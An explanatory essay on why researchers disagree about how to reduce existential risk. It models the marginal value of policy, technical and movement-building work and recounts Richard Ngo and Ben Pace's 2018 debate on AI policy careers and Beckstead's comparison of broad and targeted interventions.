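# Why researchers disagree about how to reduce existential risk: beliefs about policy, technical work and movement-building

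## How beliefs about impact channels determine which strategy looks best

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) sorts these catastrophes into four classes: humanity dies out, it stagnates permanently before its technology matures, it reaches maturity in a dismal form that nobody can repair, or it reaches maturity in good shape and then ruins itself. He argues that natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add very little risk over a century, and that most of the danger comes from human activity, above all future technologies such as advanced biotechnology and machine intelligence. He writes that estimates of 10–20% for the total risk this century were fairly typical among people who had studied the matter,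 though they rest heavily on subjective judgement. The exact definition of existential risk remains in dispute. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks, among other things, whether it should be defined by lost potential or by lost expected value.

People can try to lower existential risk through several kinds of work, or impact channels. Technical research might produce better vaccines, or methods for making AI systems do what people intend. Policy work tries to change what governments and companies do. Public advocacy tries to persuade people outside the field, and movement-building recruits and trains people who will work on the problem. These channels draw on the same limited supply of money and talent, and people who agree entirely about the danger still disagree about where the next recruit should go. Much of that disagreement comes from how often they expect each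 kind of work to succeed, before they have looked at any particular proposal.

The same thing happens in ordinary life. Two parents, Anna and Tom, want to stop cars from speeding past their children's school, and each has one free evening a week. They could guard the crossing during the evening clubs, or campaign for the council to build speed bumps, which would protect the children at all hours. Anna has watched this council ignore petitions for years and gives the campaign a one in a hundred chance of success, so she guards the crossing. Tom comes from a town where the council built speed bumps within months of being asked. He gives the campaign a one in five chance, so he starts a petition. They agree about how dangerous the road is and how well speed bumps work, but disagree about how likely the council is to build them.

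Each parent's estimate is a prior, a belief about how well a kind of work succeeds, held before seeing the evidence on a particular proposal. The past cases behind a prior are its reference class. Anna uses this council's record, and Tom uses another town's. They could argue for a long time about which class fits, because this council will make the decision but Tom's town ran better campaigns.

The marginal value of work on existential risk is the reduction in risk expected from one more unit of money or labour, given what other people are already doing. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours used to explain this with a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. If she had turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have taken it, so her counterfactual impact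 is well below a hundred lives. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the organisation gave this argument less weight, partly because employers often leave a skilled post empty when a candidate declines it. An estimate of someone's counterfactual impact in a job therefore depends partly on beliefs about how job markets work.

### The value of one more unit of work

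A short formula puts these ideas together:

**value of one more unit of work = p × f × R − h**

R is the baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe if nobody makes the intervention; f is the share of that risk the channel removes if the work succeeds; p is the probability that the extra unit brings success; and h is any risk the work adds. The result is in percentage points of existential risk.

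Two of these terms are easy to misread. The share f is a relative reduction in risk, while f × R is the absolute reduction. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) gives the example of a "20% reduction", which can mean a relative fall from 10% to 8% or an absolute fall from 30% to 10%. The term p is the amount by which extra work raises the chance that a policy passes, not that chance itself. If one more negotiator raises a treaty's chance of ratification from 50% to 50.02%, p for that negotiator is 0.0002.

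Published models have a similar shape. *How Good Is NLP?* (2021) proposes a way to rank research on language technology by its social benefit. It multiplies the probability that research succeeds by the impact of success, and treats the marginal impact of extra resources separately because a crowded field may have little left for a newcomer to do. Thorstad examines a biosecurity model in which Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assume that spending $250 billion would cut biological risk by 1% of its level. The 1% figure stands in for both p and f.

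The figures below are purely illustrative, with R at 20% and h at zero.

| Work | p | f | Risk removed by one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 0.002 | 0.3 | 0.012 percentage points |
| Policy, on a pessimist's prior | 0.0002 | 0.8 | 0.0032 percentage points |
| Policy, on an optimist's prior | 0.002 | 0.8 | 0.032 percentage points |

The pessimist and the optimist agree about the danger, about technical research and about how much good a successful policy would do. They differ tenfold on p for policy, which is enough to reverse the ranking. Technical research is nearly four times as valuable as policy for the pessimist, while policy is nearly three times as valuable as technical research for the optimist. The two channels are equally valuable when p for policy is 0.00075, or about one in 1,300. It is hard to see how anyone could tell from experience whether the true figure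 is higher or lower.

A tenfold gap is plausible. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling the resources spent on an easy problem might remove 10–100% of the damage it does, but only about 1% for a problem where progress is slow. Even *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, which argues against assuming very large differences, allows for a hundredfold spread. Both concern whole problems rather than channels, so they are only a loose guide to how much two reasonable people might disagree about p.

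The formula also applies only at the margin. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that a rule for choosing neglected problems can guide one researcher but not a whole research community, because if everyone left the crowded problems, those would soon be neglected. As more people join a channel, p will usually fall for the next arrival, so someone optimistic about policy may want the next ten people working on it but not the next thousand.

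### When the size of the risk matters

If h is zero, technical research beats policy whenever its p × f × R is larger, and R cancels because both channels in the table act on the same 20% risk. Doubling the baseline risk to 40% doubles every figure in the last column without changing their order. Two people could therefore agree on whether the risk is 2% or 50% and still disagree about what to do next. R does matter when deciding whether the work is worth doing at all, compared with curing malaria or doing nothing.

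R matters again when the options address different risks. If someone puts the risk from AI at 10% and the risk from engineered pandemics at 0.1%, pandemic work needs a p × f 100 times larger to match AI work. People can disagree widely about R. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses two estimates of annual extinction risk, 0.00016% from superforecasters (generalists with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and 0.00385% from domain experts, a 24-fold difference.

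Side effects have the same consequence, because h does not shrink when R does. Suppose that each unit of technical research also speeds up AI development a little, adding 0.005 percentage points of risk. At a baseline of 20%, technical research is still worth 0.007 points, against 0.0032 for policy on the pessimist's prior. At a baseline of 10%, technical research is worth 0.001 points and policy 0.0016, so policy ranks higher even though no one's prior has changed. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether h is close to zero. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats h as close to zero on the grounds that AI safety research is unlikely to backfire.

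Beliefs about R can also be correlated with beliefs about p. In *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), Michael Dickens sees a "disturbingly high probability" that research will not have solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, by the time superintelligent AI arrives. He therefore favours policy, particularly advocacy for regulation to slow or pause AI. If alignment is very hard, the baseline risk is higher and technical research is less likely to succeed. If R is 60% in the illustrative example and p for technical research is cut to 0.0002, technical research is worth 0.0036 points and policy 0.0096, even on the pessimist's prior. The fall in p fully explains the preference for policy in this example, though an onlooker who noticed that people with high risk estimates prefer policy might attribute the preference to those estimates.

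### Five sources of disagreement

Two people may recommend different work because they differ in their values, their estimates of the size of the risk, their prior beliefs about impact channels, their reading of the evidence on a particular proposal, or their personal fit.

Values determine which outcomes count as catastrophes and how much a percentage point of risk is worth. R is the size of the risk. Priors about channels give people estimates of p, f and h before they look at the details. *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, which Ngo wrote up with Ben Pace from their debate about AI policy careers, concerns general beliefs of this sort about where impact comes from.

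Evidence about a particular proposal changes people's estimates but doesn't necessarily bring them closer together. Suppose a senior legislator agrees to sponsor a bill, and both the pessimist and the optimist think this is ten times more likely if their extra work will tip the result than if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the pessimist's p rises from 0.0002 to about 0.002 and the optimist's from 0.002 to about 0.02. The pessimist now also ranks policy first, but their estimates still differ by a factor of about ten. Work on existential risk yields less evidence than most work because final success is a catastrophe that did not happen. Bostrom also points out that humanity has no track record of surviving the new man-made threats.

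Which strategy a person should choose also depends on personal fit. *How Good Is NLP?* writes the probability of success as p(t; r), where t is the technology and r is the researcher. A mathematician and a former diplomat could agree on every general question and still be right to choose different careers. Someone who infers people's beliefs from their jobs may therefore mistake a difference in skills for a disagreement.

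### Whether moral views change the choice of work

The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda argues that disagreement over longtermism seldom matters in practice, although values might seem the most important of the five. Longtermists hold that the effects of present actions on the far future deserve very great weight, which many other people find hard to accept. Nanda is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, and has some sympathy for person-affecting views, which focus on the interests of existing people. Yet he sees "basically no important implications" for his own actions. In his view, the case for reducing these risks rests mostly on two empirical claims: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. (His own estimate for AI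 is 10–20%.) A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which people can care about without holding any theory about future generations.

*“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* makes a similar argument. Its example of a choice that would divide the two camps is spending $30 million to make the apocalypse 0.0001% less likely, but it doubts that longtermists ever face such a choice, since that much money could probably achieve more. Even in that example, the camps are closer than they seem. If the figure means percentage points, the money would save an expected 8,000 present lives at $3,750 each, somewhat less than the $5,000 per life that Thorstad quotes for malaria bed nets.

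The formula shows why Nanda is often right. If a moral view only raises the value of each percentage point of risk removed, it multiplies the value of every option by the same number. That number cancels, as R did, so the ranking of technical research and policy doesn't change. His argument is weaker when the options differ in something other than how many percentage points they remove.

The moral dispute over whether to count future lives matters when comparing existential risk reduction with other causes. Bostrom calculates that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, then cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives in expectation. Counting only people alive today, the same cut is worth 80. At $5,000 a life, someone who counts future lives should pay up to $500 billion for it, and someone who doesn't should pay up to $400,000. Thorstad replies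 that the gap is smaller because people who survive this century still face the next one. If the risk stays at 20% in every century, the expected number of future lives in Bostrom's scenario drops to about four billion, which is fewer than the number of people alive now. How much the moral dispute matters therefore depends on how much risk people expect in later centuries. It may also depend on timing. *Should we spend a lot of time talking about longtermist philosophy?* predicts that the two camps will agree only while cheap ways of reducing risk remain, perhaps for a few decades.

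Nanda accepts that someone could reasonably put global poverty or factory farming first. A commenter on his post objected that a large risk is no reason to act without a good plan for reducing it, and added that many people in AI and biosecurity believe incautious action makes things worse. Nanda granted the point about tractability. This leaves a serious gap in his argument, because his two thresholds are claims about R, while the objection is about p and h.

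The argument fails more clearly when applied to delaying AI. Using a person-affecting standard, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people now have 40 years left on average and that superintelligent AI could raise this to 1,400 by curing ageing. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, so any risk below about 97% is acceptable. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, so the 97% figure depends heavily on the assumption that AI cures ageing. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves during a delay, the best delay is typically under ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. He also notes that on an impersonal standard, which counts everyone who might ever live, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential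 risk.

Because h counts only added existential risk, it leaves out the people who die during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. On a crude count that assumes superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay must cut the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile for someone who cares only about people now alive. For someone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives, less than a millionth of a percentage point is enough. These two people could agree on p, f, R and h for a campaign to pause AI and still disagree about whether its success would be good. *Longtermism and shorttermism can disagree on nuclear war* raises a similar problem for AI policies that carry some risk of nuclear war, since a war with survivors is much closer to extinction in badness for someone who counts only people now alive than for someone who counts future lives. Nanda works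 on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, which requires no delay. That may be why the conflict does not arise for him.

Bostrom does not present the calculation as his settled view. When *Optimal timing for superintelligence* was discussed on the forum LessWrong, a critic complained that the paper assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but thought it might form part of a more plausible view.

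Values can also change which catastrophe people try to prevent. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a shift of attention towards extreme concentration of power, which need not kill anyone. She notes that some work, such as protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, helps with both problems. Defences against engineered pandemics, however, do much more to prevent extinction than dictatorship. The philosopher William MacAskill replied that there is less than a 1% chance of an event this century that stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars, but more than a 50% chance of one that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation. A longtermist who accepts those estimates has reason to change jobs, but someone who cares mainly about people now alive may not.

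MacAskill also reported a survey from a meeting on existential security in February 2026. Respondents ranked causes for "a highly capable person who could productively work on any area", a wording that excludes personal fit. They put AI-enabled concentration of human power first, a cause that neither of Nanda's thresholds covers. Misaligned power-seeking AI came second and biological risk fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of those who attended.

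## The 2018 exchange between Richard Ngo and Ben Pace on AI policy careers

Richard Ngo and Ben Pace both wanted to reduce existential risk from AI, but in 2018 Ngo was optimistic about the value of people going into AI policy and strategy, while Pace was pessimistic. They discussed their disagreement publicly at Berkeley REACH, a community centre in California, using double crux, a method in which two people look for a claim that would change both their minds.

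For Anna and Tom, the parents with the dangerous school road, the claim might be that their council builds speed bumps when parents run a good campaign. Anna would start a petition if she came to believe this, and Tom would guard the crossing instead if he stopped believing it. They could then look up what happened to past campaigns instead of continuing the general argument. The method fails when the claim would change only one person's mind. If Anna would guard the crossing whatever the council did, because she enjoys seeing the children, no fact about the council is a crux for her.

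On the day, Ngo and Pace "didn't come anywhere near" to finding a double crux. After a lot more discussion they arrived at more general cruxes about where impact comes from, and Ngo published an account of them in October 2018. He warns readers that it is skewed, because he writes much more about his own side and doesn't give Pace's arguments in full. Pace edited the account and endorsed the wording of the cruxes as broadly accurate, but said it wasn't what he would have written if he'd had ten hours. He also said that he had put only 20 to 30 hours of thought into policy careers. A moderator held off promoting the post in the hope that Pace would write a proper reply, but eventually promoted it without one. If Pace's case seems incomplete, that may be because the summary left something out.

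### Pace's case for high-variance strategies

Pace's view starts from heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. Ngo gives wealth as an example and height as a contrast, since no one is as tall as 100 people combined. As a rule of thumb, the blogger Ben Kuhn calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the top few percent of outcomes are a large multiple of the typical one. By his figures, the median person in the world lives on $2,500 a year and the top 1% live on $45,000, which is 18 times as much.

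If projects' impact is distributed this way, that changes which projects are worth trying. Suppose that 99 projects out of 100 each do one unit of good and the last does 1,000. Making every ordinary project 10% better adds about 10 units, while turning one of them into a second outlier adds 999. But if an outlier does only five units, a second one adds just four, so improving the ordinary projects is better. The two options are equally good when an outlier does about 11 times as much good as an ordinary project.

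Pace thinks the impact small groups can have has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution. Google and Wikipedia are among the cases in dispute. He concludes that people should put significant effort into learning to use high-variance strategies, which usually achieve nothing and occasionally achieve a great deal. He also thinks AI policy is a poor place to get big wins or to learn that way of thinking, partly because politicians abandon projects when the public loses interest. He believes that in other areas, talented and determined people can often spot a place to win and then carry out the plan.

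People can agree that impact is heavy-tailed and still disagree about how heavy the tail is. A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people* warns that some distributions described as heavy-tailed have rather thin tails in practice. One example multiplies two normally distributed traits, such as intelligence and effort, each with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The top 1% of people then start at only about one and a half times the average, a much smaller spread than Pace's argument requires.

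Pace's argument also depends on the long tail of outcomes being good. He thinks it is, because most projects do nothing, while a few solve open problems or make it easier for people to coordinate. A commenter objected that small groups of passionate people have often changed the world for the worse, and suggested that the First World War might not have happened without the Black Hand, the Serbian secret society behind the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Ngo agreed that bad outcomes can have long tails too, and gave as examples revolutions, environmentalist campaigns against genetically engineered crops, scepticism about global warming and "perhaps also OpenAI". In the formula for the value of work, both the benefit and h, the risk the work adds, can therefore be heavy-tailed. The objection doesn't favour policy over startups or research, though, since the same commenter gave communism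 as an example of a policy with a disastrous tail.

### Success and counterfactual impact

Ngo accepts that success has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution, but he thinks impact is often distributed very differently. If Facebook had not become the leading social network, MySpace would have, and Leibniz would have made Newton's discoveries if Newton had not. Global markets and network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join it) turn small differences in quality into huge differences in earnings. If one search engine is 5% better than its rival and takes 90% of the market, its founders become enormously rich, but the world gains only the 5% improvement.

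He also thinks the winners have less power than they seem to. Facebook's executives depend on their users' trust and have to worry about antitrust cases, and Wikipedia's founders depend on editors who are committed to impartiality.

The Newton example is the strongest of these because Leibniz did develop calculus independently, whereas nobody has observed a world in which MySpace won. Another commenter argued that startups are harder to replace than discoveries, because a company's arbitrary early choices can determine who uses its product. Once the company depends on that audience, it can't easily change course, and network effects keep out rivals that would have chosen differently. Two possible companies might therefore grow equally large but affect a billion users in different ways. The commenter could think of few convincing examples but suggested Twitter as a possible one.

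Ngo also argued that, apart from information technology, Western societies had changed very little in the last fifty years, and that even information technology had done little for labour productivity. He withdrew the productivity claim when a commenter pointed out that, on a prominent view in economics, information technology was a major cause of the revival in American productivity growth from the 1990s to the mid-2000s. The retraction does not affect the replacement argument, which concerns who else would have built the technology, not how much the technology mattered.

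A larger problem is that government advisers are replaceable too, like the surgeon in the earlier example. Ngo could answer that the replacement would care less about existential risk and give different advice. That is plausible, but Pace could likewise answer that a founder who cares about existential risk would build a different company than a rival would. Replaceability lowers the value of both careers, so it favours policy only if advisers are harder to replace than founders.

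### Unusual goals and ordinary methods

Ngo doubts that small groups often have large effects, yet he thinks a small group is having a large influence on existential risk. He says he isn't sure how to resolve this tension, and borrows an analogy from the economist Tyler Cowen, who observes that the investor Ray Dalio made billions from one basic point about real interest rates, though it isn't obvious that he knew better than anyone else in general. Ngo suggests that the people who identified existential risk as a priority may be in a similar position, since a taste for science fiction helps someone take the subject seriously but is not much help in founding a company.

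He therefore separates high-impact goals from high-variance strategies. A startup with a crazy idea will probably do best by joining Y Combinator (a programme that funds and advises new companies), raising venture capital and following the standard advice, rather than by executing the idea in crazy ways. People who want to reduce existential risk could likewise copy what successful movements have done. Ngo also doubts that many untried shortcuts remain, because entrepreneurs already have strong incentives to reach millions of people, even when they see no clear way to profit.

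The analogy with startups is limited. Thousands of founders have followed the standard advice, and investors have seen how often it fails, but fewer movements have tried to make a technology safe before it caused a disaster. Copying the successful movements also leaves out any that used the same methods and failed, and estimating p requires those cases. If one good insight is no evidence of general ability, it is also no evidence of political ability.

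Ngo and Pace reached different conclusions, but Ngo reports that they agreed policy work is much more valuable for someone who thinks very strategically and unconventionally, and that such a person will probably find useful things to do outside the standard path.

### How hard it is to influence a government

Ngo's main argument for policy is that governments have great leverage, because they operate on a huge scale and can force people to comply. His examples of massive successes from the past half-century are space technology, the internet, and the eradication of smallpox and polio (though polio is not quite eradicated), all of which governments drove. He also cites the fall in poverty across Asia. He finds it hard to assign credit for that, but to the extent that any small group was responsible, he credits Asian governments and the policies of leaders such as Deng Xiaoping and Lee Kuan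 Yew.

These cases are good evidence about f, the share of a problem that a successful policy can remove, but much weaker evidence about p, the chance that one more person brings the policy about. Deng and Lee led their countries, whereas a young policy researcher has to persuade someone who does. A list of government achievements also leaves out everyone who tried to persuade a government and failed.

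Ngo anticipates part of this. He replies that influencing governments is hard, but so are most of the rare, enormous successes that Pace is looking for. He also thinks that "from the outside view, our chances are pretty good", because the movement has competent and committed people, links to leading universities and technology companies, and enough money for extensive lobbying. Some of its members probably already have friends who will end up in top government positions. He adds that the movement is correct, "which usually helps". It lacks widespread popular support, but he doesn't think it needs this for targeted changes that neither political side has much reason to resist. It also doesn't know which changes to ask for, which he thinks makes policy research more valuable.

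An outside view normally starts from how often similar efforts succeed. Ngo lists the movement's advantages but gives no success rate for other groups that had them. Pace could accept every item on the list and still expect the effort to fail.

One commenter tried to fill this gap with evidence on lobbying. The United States had about 12,000 active federal lobbyists, according to a 2011 estimate, and interest groups spent $3.5 billion on federal lobbying in 2012. One percent of that activity would take 120 lobbyists and $35 million a year. The commenter thought this was far more than AI policy advocates could use at the time, and that spending so much before knowing which policies would help would be a mistake. Corporations and trade associations accounted for more than 84% of federal lobbying expenditure. Groups organised around an issue or ideology accounted for only 2%, or about $70 million,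 so a $35 million campaign would have been half the size of all their lobbying combined.

The evidence that lobbying works is mixed. The investment-research firm Strategas compared the S&P 500 share index with the 50 companies that spent the most on lobbying relative to their assets, and called lobbying a "spectacular investment". A former client of the firm remembered the research as extremely poorly done, with only a few years of data and too many ways to pick a flattering result. A 2011 meta-analysis found that politically active companies perform better, but successful companies can also afford more political activity. Only about 10% of companies lobby, which would be surprising if the returns were so high. This may be partly because newcomers lack the contacts in Congress that established lobbyists spent years making.

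Even if lobbying earns companies a high return, it may not work as well for people worried about AI. A company often wants a tax break or a contract that few voters will notice. The National Rifle Association is a closer comparison, because it campaigns on a contested public issue. It reportedly influenced 45 senators to block a rule on assault weapons despite strong public support for gun control. But the association was defending existing law, while advocates of AI regulation usually want new laws. The lobbying figures make it hard to believe that organised groups have no influence on governments, but we can't use them to tell whether p is 0.002 or 0.0002.

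Ngo mentioned another route that avoids legislatures. He thought several major AI laboratories would probably act on good suggestions for coordinating to make AI safer, if anyone had them. He also thought that if advanced AI took a long time to arrive, a government would quite likely end up running a major laboratory, and that it might follow the same advice. A person could share Pace's low opinion of politicians and still find work on such advice worthwhile.

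### Having ideas ready for a crisis

Ngo's more specific route to influence begins a few decades in the future, when AI systems that are still less generally intelligent than humans cause mass unemployment, large security breaches or some other shock. Governments panic and turn to AI policy advisers. If capable people who care about existential risk have spent decades working out what to recommend, they are the obvious choice for those jobs.

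The idea comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Ngo's example of success is the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London that strongly influenced Margaret Thatcher's policies. He adds that groups of like-minded people can do this kind of work together, which makes him less worried that policy work will teach them the wrong mindset.

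If he is right, ordinary years are a poor guide to a policy's chances. Suppose a proposal has a 0.1% chance of passing in an ordinary year and a 20% chance in a crisis year, and one year in ten brings a crisis. Its average chance is about 2.1% a year, nearly all of it from the crisis years. Someone who judged the proposal by ordinary years alone would underestimate its chances about twentyfold. Pace's claim that politicians lose interest when the public does would fit this pattern, since their interest would return with the next crisis.

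The Thatcher example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ngo chose it knowing how it turned out. Other think tanks had proposals ready too, and a sympathetic prime minister might have found similar policies without the institute's help. A crisis can also produce bad laws quickly. One commenter expected hasty AI legislation to be no better than existing computer crime laws, and thought AI was the best candidate for a new "Sputnik Moment", a shock that sets off a race, as the Soviet satellite launch did in 1957. The commenter took this as a reason to have better proposals ready, but a crisis may also help people whose proposals make AI more dangerous.

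Ngo assumes that AI develops slowly enough to cause smaller shocks before it becomes dangerous on a larger scale. Carrick Flynn's case for readiness, in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, depends less on a long wait. He argues that there might be only a very narrow window in which a large and sophisticated mobilisation is necessary, so being able to act at short notice is extremely valuable. Transformer's later article *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recommends a similar strategy of drafting blueprints for regulation that isn't politically possible yet, in case a stunning new capability or a high-profile failure raises concern. It says advocates should ideally follow this path alongside two others, one of which is making what progress they can under present politics.

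### Finding a solution and using it well

Ngo also names some deeper beliefs that may have caused the disagreement. He thought researchers would probably find a technical solution to AI safety, but that most solutions would still require careful oversight, which he put at "maybe 50-50". Pace thought a technical solution was improbable, but that people would probably implement one well if they had it.

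In a simple model, the chance of a good outcome is S × I, where S is the probability that researchers find a solution in time and I is the probability that people use it well once they have it. Raising I by one percentage point adds S points to that chance, and raising S by one point adds I points. If policy work raises I and technical work raises S, a one-point gain from policy work is worth S/I times as much as a one-point gain from technical work. Apart from Ngo's 50-50, the figures below are illustrative.

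| | S | I | Chance of a good outcome | Value of policy relative to technical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40% | 1.6 |
| Pace | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18% | 0.22 |

The two ratios differ about sevenfold. Pace's beliefs imply that better policy usually doesn't help because there is no solution to implement, while Ngo's imply that a solution will probably exist and the danger is that people misuse or ignore it.

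The comparison assumes that a percentage point of I is as easy to gain as a percentage point of S, which is doubtful when one of them is already at 90%. On Pace's figures, perfect policy would raise the chance of a good outcome from 18% to 20%, while a guaranteed technical solution would raise it to 90%. On Ngo's figures, perfect policy would raise the chance from 40% to 80%, while a guaranteed technical solution would raise it to 50%. If a unit of work closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, policy work raises the chance four times as much as technical work on Ngo's figures, and one thirty-sixth as much on Pace's.

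This may help explain why Ngo and Pace found no double crux on the day. Much of their written exchange concerns p for policy work. But if perfect policy would remove only 2 of the 82 points of risk listed for Pace in the table, he could concede everything Ngo says about lobbying and crises and still prefer technical work. Ngo and Pace probably disagreed on both f and p, whereas the pessimist and optimist in the earlier table agreed on f and disagreed on p.

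A low S favours technical work only if policy affects only I. Michael Dickens shares Pace's doubts but, in *Where I am donating in 2024*, favours slowing or pausing AI, which would give researchers more time and so raise S. On Pace's figures, using policy to raise S by one point is worth four and a half times as much as using it to raise I by one point. Technical research can also affect both terms, because companies are more likely to use a safety method that is cheap and easy to check.

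The same figures suggest why Pace might favour high-variance strategies. One commenter proposed that people should gamble when they think humanity is on course to fail and avoid gambling when they think it is on course to survive. Another replied that lowering the risk is good at any level, but agreed that the starting level could matter if projects sometimes backfire. Suppose a project is equally likely to halve the risk or to double it, up to a maximum of 100%. If the risk starts at 32%, the possible results are 16% and 64%, which average 40%, so the project does harm. At the 82% implied by Pace's figures, the results are 41% and 100%, which average about 70%, so the project helps. At Ngo's 60%, they are 30% and 100%, which average 65%, so it does harm. The project lowers the risk on average only if the risk starts above two-thirds. Pace seems to have expected most failed projects to do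 nothing, in which case gambling is attractive at any level of risk.

Ngo also gave more credence than Pace to long timelines, in which advanced AI is decades away, and to a slow takeoff, in which AI improves gradually once it approaches human ability. Both make policy work look more promising, because they leave time for advisers to reach senior positions and make a frightening but survivable incident more likely to come first. If AI went from unremarkable to overwhelming within a few months, there might be no crisis in which to use the prepared ideas.

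Pace and Ngo still disagreed about what kind of community should do the work, with Pace favouring a narrower, more committed one and Ngo a broader, more diverse one. Ngo pointed out that many people work better within a system than outside it. Some would do well in a PhD on AI safety but could not teach themselves research from scratch, and some could run an excellent policy research group but not an excellent startup. He counted himself among those who need a "default" path, and thought it worth having even if it reduced the pressure on others to be entrepreneurial. This argument is partly about personal fit, so Pace could accept it for those people and still advise a gifted entrepreneur to stay out of policy.

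### What they did later

Ngo went on to work at OpenAI, which he had offered as a possible example of a small group doing harm. Hsu, in *Dreamers and Doomers*, introduces him as an independent researcher who had recently resigned from its Governance team, where he worked on forecasting the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. That job was closer to his idea of advising AI laboratories than to a career in government. He remained interested in politics, and Ngo (2025) is titled *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*. Someone could agree that AI safety needs such thinking and still doubt that most people should take policy jobs.

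Pace had written in 2018 that he would be "really super happy" if the discussion changed his mind. Whether it did is unclear.

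## General progress or work on named risks

Ngo and Pace disagreed about how to reduce the risk from AI, but both assumed that people should pick a danger and work on it. The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) treats that as an open question in his doctoral thesis. Targeted approaches aim at a specific effect on the long-term future, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Broad approaches, such as improving education for talented young people, rely on ripple effects that no one can foresee in detail. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls in between. In a talk that July, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, he described the choice as between preparing for particular pivotal challenges and making humanity better at dealing with whatever challenges arise.

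A third parent at Anna and Tom's school might spend her free evening teaching the children to judge danger for themselves, rather than working on road safety. This would help a little with traffic, deep water and dangers no one has thought of yet, but it would protect the children less from speeding cars than a crossing guard would.

Beckstead gives reasons for both general progress and work on named risks. He argues that reducing existential risk is worthwhile even for someone who knows very little about the far future, and that markets, governments and philanthropists have little incentive to do it. Other lasting changes are harder to plan, so he suggests pursuing them indirectly, such as by improving education, science or the political system. No one could have predicted the effects of Jesus's life, and even people who knew that the US Constitution would matter for a long time would have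 struggled to say which measures to push for.

Future people will also know more than we do. *Broad vs. narrow interventions* (2022), a wiki entry, quotes Beckstead's example of a man in 1500 who reads a novel featuring a telephone and wants future people to have good long-distance communication. Trying to design a telephone would be pointless, because he knows so little about how one might work. He would do better to become a teacher, or to defend science against political and religious threats, so that later generations can invent the telephone.

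In an online discussion of the talk, Beckstead said that better coordination, access to information, motives and individual capabilities would help with most challenges. He thought that improving these would probably have helped with every item on a list that included nuclear weapons, the 1918 flu and the 2008 financial crisis. Critics replied that it is extremely hard to make a whole population wiser or more cooperative, and that more capable individuals can do more damage. Beckstead said he was describing where to look for opportunities and had no specific projects ready for funding.

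Someone could favour broad work on institutions but see little long-term value in faster economic growth. Beckstead distinguishes speeding up development from changing its direction. Edison mostly sped it up, because someone else would have invented the light bulb later if he hadn't. The US Constitution is an example of changing direction, because it could easily have been a different document and it still shapes American policy.

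### What each choice assumes

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity faces ten risks of 2 percentage points each. One unit of broad work cuts every risk by 0.05% of its size, which removes 0.01 points in total. One unit of targeted work cuts a single risk by 1% of its size, which removes 0.02 points, but only if the risk is real and the fix works. Targeted work therefore removes more risk on average if the chance of both is above 50%. If each unit of broad work also adds 0.005 points of risk by speeding up dangerous technology, the threshold falls to 25%.

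People who favour broad work usually think the chance of picking the right risk to work on is low. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2020) examines the objection that effects on the far future may be nearly impossible to predict, so that short-term considerations mostly decide which option is best. If that objection is right, it counts against relying on the ripple effects of general progress as well as against working on a named risk.

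### Crawford's search for a crux

Progress studies is a loose movement that tries to understand and speed up scientific, technological and economic progress. Jason Crawford, one of its leading writers, asked for help understanding his critics in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (2021). EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and XR is existential risk. Crawford pictures humanity in a car. The existential-risk side thinks the car is out of control and wants better steering before anyone accelerates. The progress side thinks the car is already slowing down, so it wants to speed up again and treats steering as secondary.

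Few of the people who replied thought that progress in general was bad, but most said that funding it wasn't the best use of the next dollar. One commenter noted that the world spends about 2% of GDP on research and development. Toby Ord suggests in *The Precipice* that it spend 0.1% of GDP on reducing existential risk, which the commenter put at about 1,000 times the current amount. On these figures, research and development gets about 20,000 times as much money as existential risk reduction. If doubling either budget did equal good, an extra dollar would therefore do about 20,000 times as much good if spent on reducing existential risk.

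That ratio probably overstates the case, because Crawford's movement wants to reform how countries fund science and approve new projects, not just slightly increase research budgets, and far fewer people work on such reforms. Another commenter had a weak impression that these reforms were still less neglected than existential risk, since many people outside the movement also work on them. The argument also holds only at the margin. Someone else would have given millions of dollars entirely to existential risk, but not trillions, because the best opportunities would run out.

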